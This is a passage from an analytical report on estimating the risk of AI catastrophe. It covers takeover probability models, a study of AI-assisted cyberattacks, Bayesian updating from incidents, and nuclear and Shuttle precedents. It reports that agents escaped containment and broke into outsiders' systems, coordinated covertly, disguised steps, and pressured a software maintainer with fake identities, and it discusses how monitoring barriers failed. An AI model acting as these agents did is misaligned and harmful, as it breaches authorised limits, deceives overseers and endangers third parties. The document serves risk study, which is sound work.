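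These most likely values add up to about 12.4%. The preprint gives every input a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. In a simulation of 1,000 runs, the median is 12.8%, and 90% of the results are between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The preprint takes its inputs from published literature rather than a new expert elicitation, and many are loose inferences. Its 45% failure probability for alignment techniques rests partly on the 40% Carlsmith gives his third premise. That premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, not how often a barrier fails when a threat tests it. The preprint also cites its agreement with expert estimates in its favour, although it used some of those estimates as inputs.

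The model treats all barriers as independent, which is hard to defend for an AI system that pretends to share its developer's goals, since the skill that gets it through training could also help it evade monitoring. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their probabilities allow, only the strongest barrier in each row would count, and the total would be about 38%. The true figure for these inputs could lie anywhere between the model's total and 38%, or below the model's total if one barrier's failure alerts the people responsible for the next.

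Treating the inputs as independent also makes the range too narrow. Alignment techniques appear in three rows, but the simulation draws a separate value for each, so a high draw in one row tends to cancel a low draw in another. In the preprint, moving all six starting probabilities together to their lowest or highest values gives a range of 8.2% to 17.9%. This is three times as wide as the 90% range, even though only six of the 23 inputs vary.

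On the right side, the preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. This score is low mainly because the formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so it doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that barriers keep the average outcome fairly mild even if people lose control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is beyond the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.

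### Definitions and judgement

| Estimate | End state | Period | Stages | Source of inputs | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | 6 | One author | Each premise conditional on the earlier ones |
| Superforecasters: 1% | The same | To 2070 | 6 | Group medians | The same, plus a direct overall estimate |
| Analytica model: mean near 5% with Carlsmith's inputs | The same | To 2070, unless the user changes it | 6, plus outside views | Carlsmith, reviewers or the user | Conditional premises, but independent uncertainty |
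| Pilditch's network: 1.7% and 6.5% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI | To 2070 and to 2100 | A network, not a chain | Mostly earlier estimates | Shared causes included |
| Bowtie preprint: 12.8% | Loss of human control, including through misuse | To 2070 | 6 threats with 2 or 3 barriers each | Published literature | Independent barriers |

The bowtie model's 12.8% is the probability of an earlier event than the one Carlsmith originally put at 5%. One of the consequences on the right side of the bowtie is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction, which three further barriers could prevent. They fail with probabilities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5, so the model's probability for that outcome is 12.8% × 0.23, or 2.9%. That outcome is the closest available match to Carlsmith's end state, and its probability is lower than his 5%.

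The estimates also depend on the type of AI system. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and, in a separate question, a 40% chance of AGI by the same date. Carlsmith thinks the different definitions make these answers compatible, though he is unsure whether they justify so large a gap. If they do, the same difference could explain why Pilditch's implied chance of AGI is half of Carlsmith's first premise. Extending the period by 30 years has a larger effect, nearly quadrupling the network's result. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, its escape from control would end or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplied by their 40% chance of AGI, this gives about 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

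None of this explains the disagreement among the nine reviewers, who all estimated the same six premises for the same period. The products of their estimates range from 0.00002% to 44%. On the fifth premise, whether $1 trillion of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, their answers range from 0.5% to 95%.

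## An assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks

An assessment of cyberattacks can start from records of real attacks and measured AI abilities, whereas the takeover models depend on inputs that nobody can yet test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assesses nine kinds of attack in this way. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. The paper estimates expected damage per year in dollars, not the probability of a catastrophe, but it covers every step from listing scenarios to producing a final distribution.

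### Four factors and two benchmarks

The scenarios range from amateurs who trick a small company into paying a false invoice to a state that steals weapons designs. In every scenario the expected damage per year is

damage = N × k × P × D

The expected yearly damage is the product of the four factors introduced earlier: the number of attackers (N), attempts per attacker per year (k), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from a success (D). In an invented example, 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success does $400,000 of damage, so victims lose $8 million a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the total would be about $40 million, because 1.5⁴ is roughly five.

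The researchers first estimated what the factors would be without AI. They used reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before AI use became widespread among attackers, and had a specialist check each baseline. These records are limited because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers reveal little about their work, especially their failures, which must be counted to estimate P.

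The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators of AI ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks were not already ranked by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways and merged the lists. They rejected most of the other benchmarks they considered, often because those used multiple-choice questions. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well a model deceives people, although two of the nine scenarios begin with deceptive emails.

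The researchers report results for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical "saturated" system that reliably solves every task they used from both benchmarks.

### The human panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which a professional gang attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scenario has ten inputs to estimate: six probabilities, the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

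Each expert estimated every input at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers under the IDEA protocol, so an expert had to supply 200 numbers per round. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. The process took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

Some answers suggest that the task was too long or too confusing. One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability. Another gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

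The discussion also showed why the number of gangs is hard to judge. AI might remove the technical obstacles to an attack, but some experts argued that the harder obstacle is joining an established ransomware operation, which may demand a deposit from newcomers. Others expected new gangs to work on their own, but some replied that victims pay only gangs known for carrying out their threats.

### Simulated experts for all nine scenarios

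Repeating this for nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore used the simulated experts described earlier, five professional profiles played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only one round of estimation, because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. The comparisons between scenarios depend entirely on the simulated experts' estimates, since the human panel covered only one of the nine.

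| Attackers | Scenario | Estimated damage with AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Diverting a company's payments | Higher, with the largest increase |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data and demanding money | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing log-in details to sell | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Overloading an online service | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a smaller company | Higher |
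| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| A leading state-level group | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| A leading state-level group | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| A state's top-priority operation | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

Estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the saturated system raised it further. The increases did not vary consistently with attacker skill, so the results don't support the view that AI mainly helps beginners or mainly helps experts. The largest increase, for amateurs, is among the least well founded, because the simulated experts attributed it to AI's ability to write personal emails and research their recipients, which neither benchmark measures.

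Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. There was little sign of this for ransomware, as the number of gangs attacking large companies barely rose. The evidence for sabotage was mixed. With AI, the number of attackers rose more for the major power company than for the regional one, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

### Which factors drive the increase

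Because the four factors multiply, Murray and colleagues divide up the change using logarithms. If AI multiplies factor i by rᵢ, that factor's share is

share = ln(rᵢ) / Σ |ln(rⱼ)|

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the chance of success, raises the damage by half and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. The total then rises ninefold. The chance of success accounts for 50% of the change, the number of attackers for 32% and the damage for 18%. A factor that fell would get a negative share.

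No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and a factor that mattered a lot in one scenario could have a negligible or negative effect in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts cited the risk of attracting the police and a lack of the necessary infrastructure.

Defenders can use this breakdown to see where to look, which they could not do with a single overall estimate. Readers also need to know the size of the increase, because a factor can account for 80% of a tiny increase.

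### Why AI seems to reduce the risk in two scenarios

Taken literally, the results imply that spies and the gangs attacking large companies would do less damage with AI than without it. This is hard to believe, because attackers who found AI unhelpful could stop using it. Damage would fall only if they didn't notice that AI was making their attacks less effective.

Murray and colleagues think two causes worked together. The simulated experts wrote that current AI tools might slow attackers down or mislead them, and small reductions compound when factors are multiplied. Four factors that each fall by 10% reduce their product by 34%. The simulated experts acknowledged that a state's best operators could probably limit how much the tools slow or mislead them.

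The other cause is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. This is unrelated to AI's effect on attackers. The earlier PERT example can serve as a baseline, with a minimum of 10 gangs, a peak of 20, a maximum of 90 and a mean of 30. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract a few more gangs might answer 15, 22 and 30, which gives a mean of 22.2. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 26%. If the same thing happened to two factors, the total would fall by about 45%.

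Murray and colleagues believe the problem also lowered individual factors in the scenarios about stolen data, stolen log-ins and overloaded services, where the total still rose because other factors increased. The count of seven out of nine is therefore probably too low, and the sizes of the seven increases are also doubtful. Analysts could avoid the problem by asking how much AI would multiply each factor and applying the answer to the whole baseline distribution. In the example, a 10% increase would then raise the mean from 30 to 33.

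### Human and simulated estimates compared

The ransomware scenario for smaller companies allows a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel estimated a much larger increase in total damage from AI at both levels of ability, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

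The two versions can thus agree on most of the inputs and still disagree hugely about the result. If the simulated estimates for gangs, attempts and damage were each 55% lower than the human ones, their product would be 11 times lower. The two versions also assumed different AI systems. For October 2025, the simulated version used a Cybench task that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. The human panel had not judged that task, so its version used one that took 11 minutes. The human experts' larger increase therefore came from a system that was weaker on Cybench, which makes the gap more striking.

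The human distribution was also so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below its mean. A lognormal distribution is this skewed only if its 95th percentile is more than nine times its median. One of nine equally weighted experts can cause this much skew, just as one seismologist's estimate can dominate a mean hazard curve. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the AI system became more capable, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no such pattern.

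It would be premature to conclude that simulated experts are always cautious. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with two other language models. Fritz also contributed to the SaferAI study, so this is not a fully independent check. Both models again came close to the human experts on probabilities. On the number of attacks they differed enormously, as the median estimates for the most capable AI system show:

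| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two language models' products differ by a factor of almost 19, although both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market. A reader could not have told from the explanations which accompanied the estimate of 27 gangs and which the estimate of 175.

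Lorenz and Fritz did find the cause of the disagreement about the size of the ransom. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The model already includes the chance of payment as a separate step, so using the lower figure counts it twice. Clearer wording brought every estimate for the least capable AI system within 6% of $550,000. The same misreading may have lowered some of SaferAI's simulated estimates.

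The discussion round made this error worse. One simulated expert had understood the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary of the other answers, it treated its own as an outlier and cut it to $275,000.

Lorenz and Fritz also found that first-round answers differed by about 2.4 percentage points when the same language model played different characters, and by 4.8 when different models played the same character. After discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. This supports the earlier concern that profiles played by a single model, like SaferAI's five, are not independent opinions. Running several models would be affordable, since the repeat with GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes.

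### Simplifications

Several simplifications push the estimated damage in known directions:

| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Leak terms are zero | Too low |
| The scenarios include no entirely new kinds of attack | Too low |
| Defenders do not respond to AI-assisted attacks | Too high |
| All attackers can use the AI system's full abilities, whatever its safeguards | Too high |

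Murray and colleagues justify assuming that defences stay fixed by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is reasonable for the systems of October 2025 but much less so for the saturated system, since companies losing several times as much money would have the reason and the time to spend more on security. The models also leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, so their results for future systems show what would happen if only the attackers' tools changed.

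The effect of the small convenience sample is harder to predict. The nine people who accepted an invitation to a long study may differ from the 34 who did not take part, and another group of nine could have produced a very different mean. The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum is not an estimate of its total cost.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. Even those comparisons need care, because a scenario with a lopsided baseline is more likely to show a fall when simulated experts narrow the range. It may then be given lower priority for a reason unrelated to AI.

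### The AI systems behind the estimates

The researchers also had to translate benchmark scores into a single level of ability. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking of tasks by difficulty. These positions add up to 113. A system that solved the tasks in order could complete 14 before its total exceeded 113, so the researchers assumed that attackers had AI able to solve the first 14 tasks. The real system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so a single ranking describes its abilities poorly.

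The BountyBench scores were also out of date because the public table did not yet include newer models, so Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimated what AI could do even in October 2025. Developers have since released much more capable systems, and the results for "current" AI now describe attackers using older AI systems. Analysts can enter a newer system's scores without questioning the experts again, but only up to the saturated level. Beyond that level, the benchmarks cannot distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, and the experts gave no estimates.

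## Updating the estimate from incidents and evaluations

The cyberattack estimates described AI systems that developers soon overtook, and any other assessment will date in the same way. Analysts can still correct a model whose final stage nobody has observed, because every catastrophe has to pass through earlier stages and some of those happen often enough to count. For a stage that every catastrophe on a pathway must pass,

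catastrophes per year = (times per year that the stage happens) × (chance that the rest then follows)

Analysts can use incidents to correct the first factor directly. For the invented company whose AI agent sometimes acts outside its limits, the risk model implies 0.17 containment failures a year. If the company saw two in the first year, the model would probably be wrong, because the chance of two or more failures at that rate is only 1.3%.

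The estimate should rise more if extreme challenges broke containment than if minor ones did. In the model, minor challenges break containment an average of 0.1 times a year. Suppose the experts are about as confident in that figure as if they had seen half a failure in five years. If minor challenges then cause two failures in one year, the new rate is 2.5 failures in six years, or 0.42 a year, and the frequency of catastrophe rises only from 0.0026 to 0.0029. The model's rate for extreme challenges is 0.02 failures a year, or half a failure in 25 years. If extreme challenges caused both failures, the new rate is 2.5 in 26 years and the frequency of catastrophe rises to about 0.010. A company that counts its incidents without recording their severity can't distinguish these two cases.

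### Precursors at nuclear plants

NRC has studied reactor incidents this way since 1979, following a recommendation from the group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. It looks for precursors, events that complete some but not all stages of an accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff rank precursors by the conditional probability of core damage. Staff take the plant's risk model, set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, and calculate the chance that the remaining failures would have followed. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary failure probability, because it might have failed on another day.

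The Surry accident in which a relief valve sticks open after a power failure shows the arithmetic. Its frequency was 3.4 in 100 million per year, the product of a string of failures. Setting a failure to 1 means dividing by its old probability or frequency:

| What has already happened | Chance that the rest of this sequence follows |
|---|---|
| The plant has lost outside power | 3.4 in 10 million |
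| One diesel generator has also failed to start | 2.6 in 100,000 |
| Both diesel generators have failed to start | 1.9 in 1,000 |

A full analysis adds every other sequence that the event makes possible.

A precursor can also be a broken part that wasn't needed at the time. NRC staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and NRC counts it as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. One entry for 2024 is an oil leak from a diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, listed at 195 days. If one of the Surry generators had been out of order for that long, this sequence alone would have added 1.3 in a million to the probability of core damage.

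The incident provides evidence about the early stages of an accident, but this method still takes the probability of the later stages from the risk model. If the model overestimates the reliability of the last barrier, the method will underestimate the danger of every precursor.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Two sets of AI agents acted outside their authorised scope that month. The first incident happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, chiefly an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The second happened during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents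 targeted real people and organisations, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

| Stage | Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their task | Happened | Happened |
| They leave their isolated environment | Happened | Not tested, since AISI had allowed internet access |
| They target outsiders | Happened | Happened |
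| They get into outsiders' systems | Happened | Failed in the most serious case, when the maintainer refused the code |
| They stay unnoticed | 11 days at OpenAI | About three days |
| They carry on after people respond | OpenAI began stopping the runs | AISI ended the runs within an hour |
| Catastrophe | Did not happen | Did not happen |

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's own barriers did worse, often because of how staff responded to an alert rather than a failure to raise one. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June about earlier activity in the same system. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July they made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. An event tree with one fork for "monitoring detects the agent" would have left out the staff's response.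 If an alert goes off 90% of the time and staff then stop the run in half of those cases, the barrier works 45% of the time.

The incident also undermines the assumption that each agent's attempt is independent of the others'. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Once one agent found a way past a barrier, the others could use it too.

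The incident provides less evidence about the last stages of a takeover. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking lasting power. But many agents joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents also disguised some of their steps, though only on a small scale. An analyst should therefore raise the probability that containment fails by a lot, and the probability that an agent would deceive its overseers by a smaller amount.

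A precursor calculation for the AISI case could start by setting the probability of the attempt to insert malicious code to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers accept such code 20% of the time, that accepted code has a 10% chance of spreading widely before anyone notices, and that the damage then has a 0.1% chance of reaching the 40,000 deaths that define the end state. The probability of reaching the end state after the attempt is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. The 20% stays in the calculation even though the real maintainer refused. AISI considers that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

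Better estimates would need more detail about incidents than companies usually publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further under other circumstances. An analyst needs both facts to decide which stages can be given a probability of 1 and what to assume about the next stage.

### Updating a rate from test runs

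AISI ran its exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. A beta distribution makes it easy to combine such a count with an earlier estimate. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and the event occurs in k of n runs, the new distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with a mean of

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The prior thus works like α events in α + β earlier runs. An estimate based on the weak prior Beta(1, 9) moves from 10% to 8.3% (11/132), and one based on the stronger prior Beta(2, 198) moves from 1% to 3.7% (12/322).

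The second person shouldn't accept the 3.7% without looking further. Under the Beta(2, 198) prior, the chance of ten or more such runs in 122 was about 1 in 2,700. A result that surprising suggests that the prior was badly wrong or described different conditions from those of the test.

The total also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Mean, starting from Beta(1, 9) |
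|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 4.4% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 1.9% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.3% |

### Why these are not deployment rates

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and opened internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The public doesn't use the models under these conditions.

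The runs weren't independent either. Most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. Nine runs of Mythos 5 therefore carry less information than nine unrelated events would.

Incident reports also introduce a selection effect, because they rarely cover exercises in which nothing happens. If AISI had run ten other exercises of the same size with no such behaviour, the overall share would be 10 in 1,342, or 0.7%. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for cases it may have missed, which could raise or lower the figure.

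Finally, a newer model may have better training against this behaviour, or may be more capable of carrying it through.

### Discounting the evidence

Analysts can allow for dependence and age by counting each run as a fraction w of a run, which makes the mean (α + wk) / (α + β + wn). With w = 0.1, the 122 runs count as 12.2. The mean then moves from 10% to 9.0% under the weak prior and from 1% to 1.4% under the stronger one. No formula gives w, so analysts should try several values and show how the result changes.

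A smaller w gives the evidence less weight but doesn't correct for test conditions that were riskier than normal use. That correction requires a second factor, the ratio of the rate under deployment safeguards to the rate in the test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in production. But these were the developer's own preliminary experiments, on a different test from AISI's, so simply dividing by 100 would be rash. Suppose an analyst thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 1, 1/10 or 1/100. The mean ratio is then 0.37, which lowers the 9.0% estimate to 3.3%, and nearly all of the remaining 3.3% comes from the possibility that the safeguards make no difference.

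The 3.3% still applies only to very hard hacking tasks. If one in 10,000 deployed tasks is of this kind, the overall rate is 3.3 incidents per million tasks, or 33 a day at ten million tasks a day. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, so either many incidents go unnoticed or one of the inputs is much too high. The analyst should recheck the inputs.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

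After T years without a catastrophe, the usual 95% upper limit on a constant rate is about 3/T per year. Half a year of using a new ability without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates above about six per year, which is already higher than anyone's estimate.

The record provides more evidence about the later barriers once there have been many precursors. If agents had broken containment 50 times without causing a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a containment failure leads to one would be about 6%. This limit applies only if the next failure resembles the previous 50, most of which would probably be minor.

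Extinction also raises the problem of observation selection. It would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After humanity has survived ten years, an ordinary update lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 26%. Some people would leave it at 50%, because anyone able to do the calculation was certain to find that humanity had survived. Others defend the update because survival was still much more likely if the risk was low.

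The dispute makes little practical difference for AI so far, because after one year the ordinary update lowers the chance that the high risk estimate is correct only from 50% to 47%. The problem also doesn't affect estimates for an attack that kills 40,000 people, since plenty of observers would survive it.

### When to start again

Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that analysts should update an estimate when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation or a failed assumption. They recommended listing the assumptions and evidence behind each input, so that analysts can see which assumptions a new event has overturned. AISI's experience shows the need for this. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't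 revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

If an incident changes only the estimate of how often something happens, analysts can update that input and recalculate. If it reveals a route or dependence missing from the model, as the messages between OpenAI's agents did, they have to redraw the pathway and question the experts again.

An old model's record still provides some evidence about its successor. The update for Mythos 5 gave Beta(10, 43), with a mean of 18.9%. For a successor, an analyst might keep the mean but only a fifth of the weight, which gives Beta(2, 8.6). Fifty runs without unsanctioned actions would then bring the estimate down to 3.3%. If the old record kept its full weight, the estimate would be 9.7%, mostly because of data from a model no longer in use.

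A new safeguard needs its own failure-rate estimate, and the incident that prompted it is a poor test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but during the investigation it had tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in that incident. Their failure rate against a different kind of attack could be much higher, and only tests with attacks the designers haven't seen would reveal that rate.

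## Testing whether the result is valid

An estimate can be up to date and still be wrong. A reviewer who asks whether it is valid is really asking four questions, each with its own test:

- Is the arithmetic coherent? The reviewer recalculates the result from the inputs.
- Would another team get the same answer? A second team analyses the same system without seeing the first team's work.
- Are the inputs calibrated? Analysts compare experts' ranges with known answers, as in calibration scoring.
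- Does the model cover what matters? Reviewers look for incidents that fit none of its pathways.

An assessment can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, two teams may agree because both left out the same pathway, and accurate failure rates for pumps help little if the main danger is a fire. Reactor engineers have asked these questions for half a century, so their record is the best guide to how an AI assessment might go wrong.

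### The 1978 review of the reactor study

The NRC appointed a review group in July 1977, after a long dispute over the Reactor Safety Study. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no side. After a year's work, the group reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that it could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. It was certain that the study's error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

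They could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low because they had found errors in both directions. The study team had underestimated it by dealing poorly with single causes that disable several parts. But the team had also used cautious assumptions from reactor regulation and ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, both of which made the probability too high. Harold Lewis, the chairman, repeated the conclusion on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen, the study's director, agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

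The group found faults on most of the four questions. The study team had used some wrong statistical methods, and many of the inputs were based on little data. The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team claimed. It also called the study "inscrutable" because outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end, which had weakened the peer review that should have caught the errors.

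Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more wherever there was enough data or expertise. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

The nuclear industry thought the group had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, estimates that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst four times too low. But it also estimates that the error ranges were 13 times too narrow, which supports the critics on this point. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study it examines, reports the same institute's milder view that the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

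### Core damage since 1975

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A broad worldwide count gives eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. The study's rate implies only 0.75 accidents in that time. This looks like a clear failure, but the verdict depends heavily on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
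|---|---|---|
| Every accident in the broad count | 8 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Reactors that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 940 |
| The same accidents, counting Fukushima's three reactors once | 3 | 4% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 17% |
| American plants only, over about 4,000 reactor-years | 1 | 18% |

One tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, so they don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study never examined. The last row is the fairest test of the study's number because the study analysed two American plants, and one accident in that row is only mildly surprising. The industry's most likely correction fits that accident less well. If the correction applies to the core-melt frequency and the true rate was 12 times lower than the study's estimate, the chance of at least one American accident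 was 1.7%. If the true rate was four times higher than the estimate, the chance was 55%.

The broad count is the better test of the claim that core melts anywhere are too rare to plan for. Before 1975, many people in the field believed a severe accident would happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of two or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is about 1 in 9,000.

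Modern vendors make similar claims for their new designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites one core-damage incident in 1.6 million years for the French-designed EPR. Accidents at older reactors can't refute this figure, and experience with the new ones can't confirm it, because even a hundred of them running for 60 years without an accident would only rule out rates above about 1 in 2,000 reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, conclude that the method is weakest at estimating the overall level of risk and that analysts should supplement it with statistics from actual events.

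The inputs have proved more reliable than the totals. The NRC has compared the failure rates of selected parts with operating experience and found them generally consistent. Experts in early studies set the frequencies of initiating events too high, which made the results too pessimistic. The more serious mistakes were omissions, which better failure rates for parts such as pumps would not have revealed. The Reactor Safety Study lacked detailed fire models, which analysts built after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Early studies also mostly ignored reactors that were shut down or running at low power, which a French study later showed can be about as dangerous as reactors at full power.

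### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, while managers said as little as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose one.

The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right, and less than one in a million if the managers' had been. The record therefore rules out the managers' official estimate. It can't confirm the engineers' exact figure, because two losses fit any constant rate from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

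The official figure did not come from a full probabilistic risk assessment, so its failure is better evidence about the people who supplied the judgement than about the method. NASA later adopted the method, and its retrospective analysis put the risk at around 1 in 10 for early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic about the shuttle as it was at the time. AI developers who estimate the risk of their own products are in the same position as NASA's managers, because they have a schedule to keep and a reason to prefer the lower number.

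### Whether two teams agree

During the 1980s and 1990s, the European Commission organised benchmark exercises to find out how much a result depends on who calculates it. In one, 15 teams from 11 countries estimated the chances of human error in the same tasks at a nuclear plant. Their answers differed by orders of magnitude, even among teams that used the same method. In a later exercise, seven teams assessed the same ammonia store, and their estimates of how often some accidents would happen also differed by orders of magnitude.

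An exercise on a reactor's backup water supply helped show where such differences come from. The teams first worked alone, then used a common fault tree, and then common data too. The spread in their estimates shrank at each step. Much of the disagreement therefore came from decisions about what to include and how the parts fit together, which the percentiles in a report usually don't reflect.

Probability estimates for very rare disasters have shown similar gaps, as with the two estimates for influenza research. Beard and colleagues also describe two analyses of extreme solar storms. One of the researchers involved concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

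Nobody has run a full exercise of this kind on an AI pathway. The ransomware scenario comes closest. In it, two language models followed the same instructions but gave estimates of the number of attacks that differed by a factor of 19. A full exercise could follow the European steps. Several teams would first build their own models of one pathway, then repeat the work using the same diagram, and then use the same expert answers as well. If most of the spread in their estimates disappeared only when they used the same diagram, developers would learn little from one team's percentiles, however carefully calculated. Jackson and colleagues warn that even comparing the outputs is hard when each group has chosen a different type of model.

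### What the reactor studies found despite their totals

Defenders of the method say that it is mainly useful for finding weaknesses, and that it does this even if its overall estimate is wrong. A committee of nine reactor experts argued this in a review that Taylor sent to the NRC's commissioners (*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, 1990).

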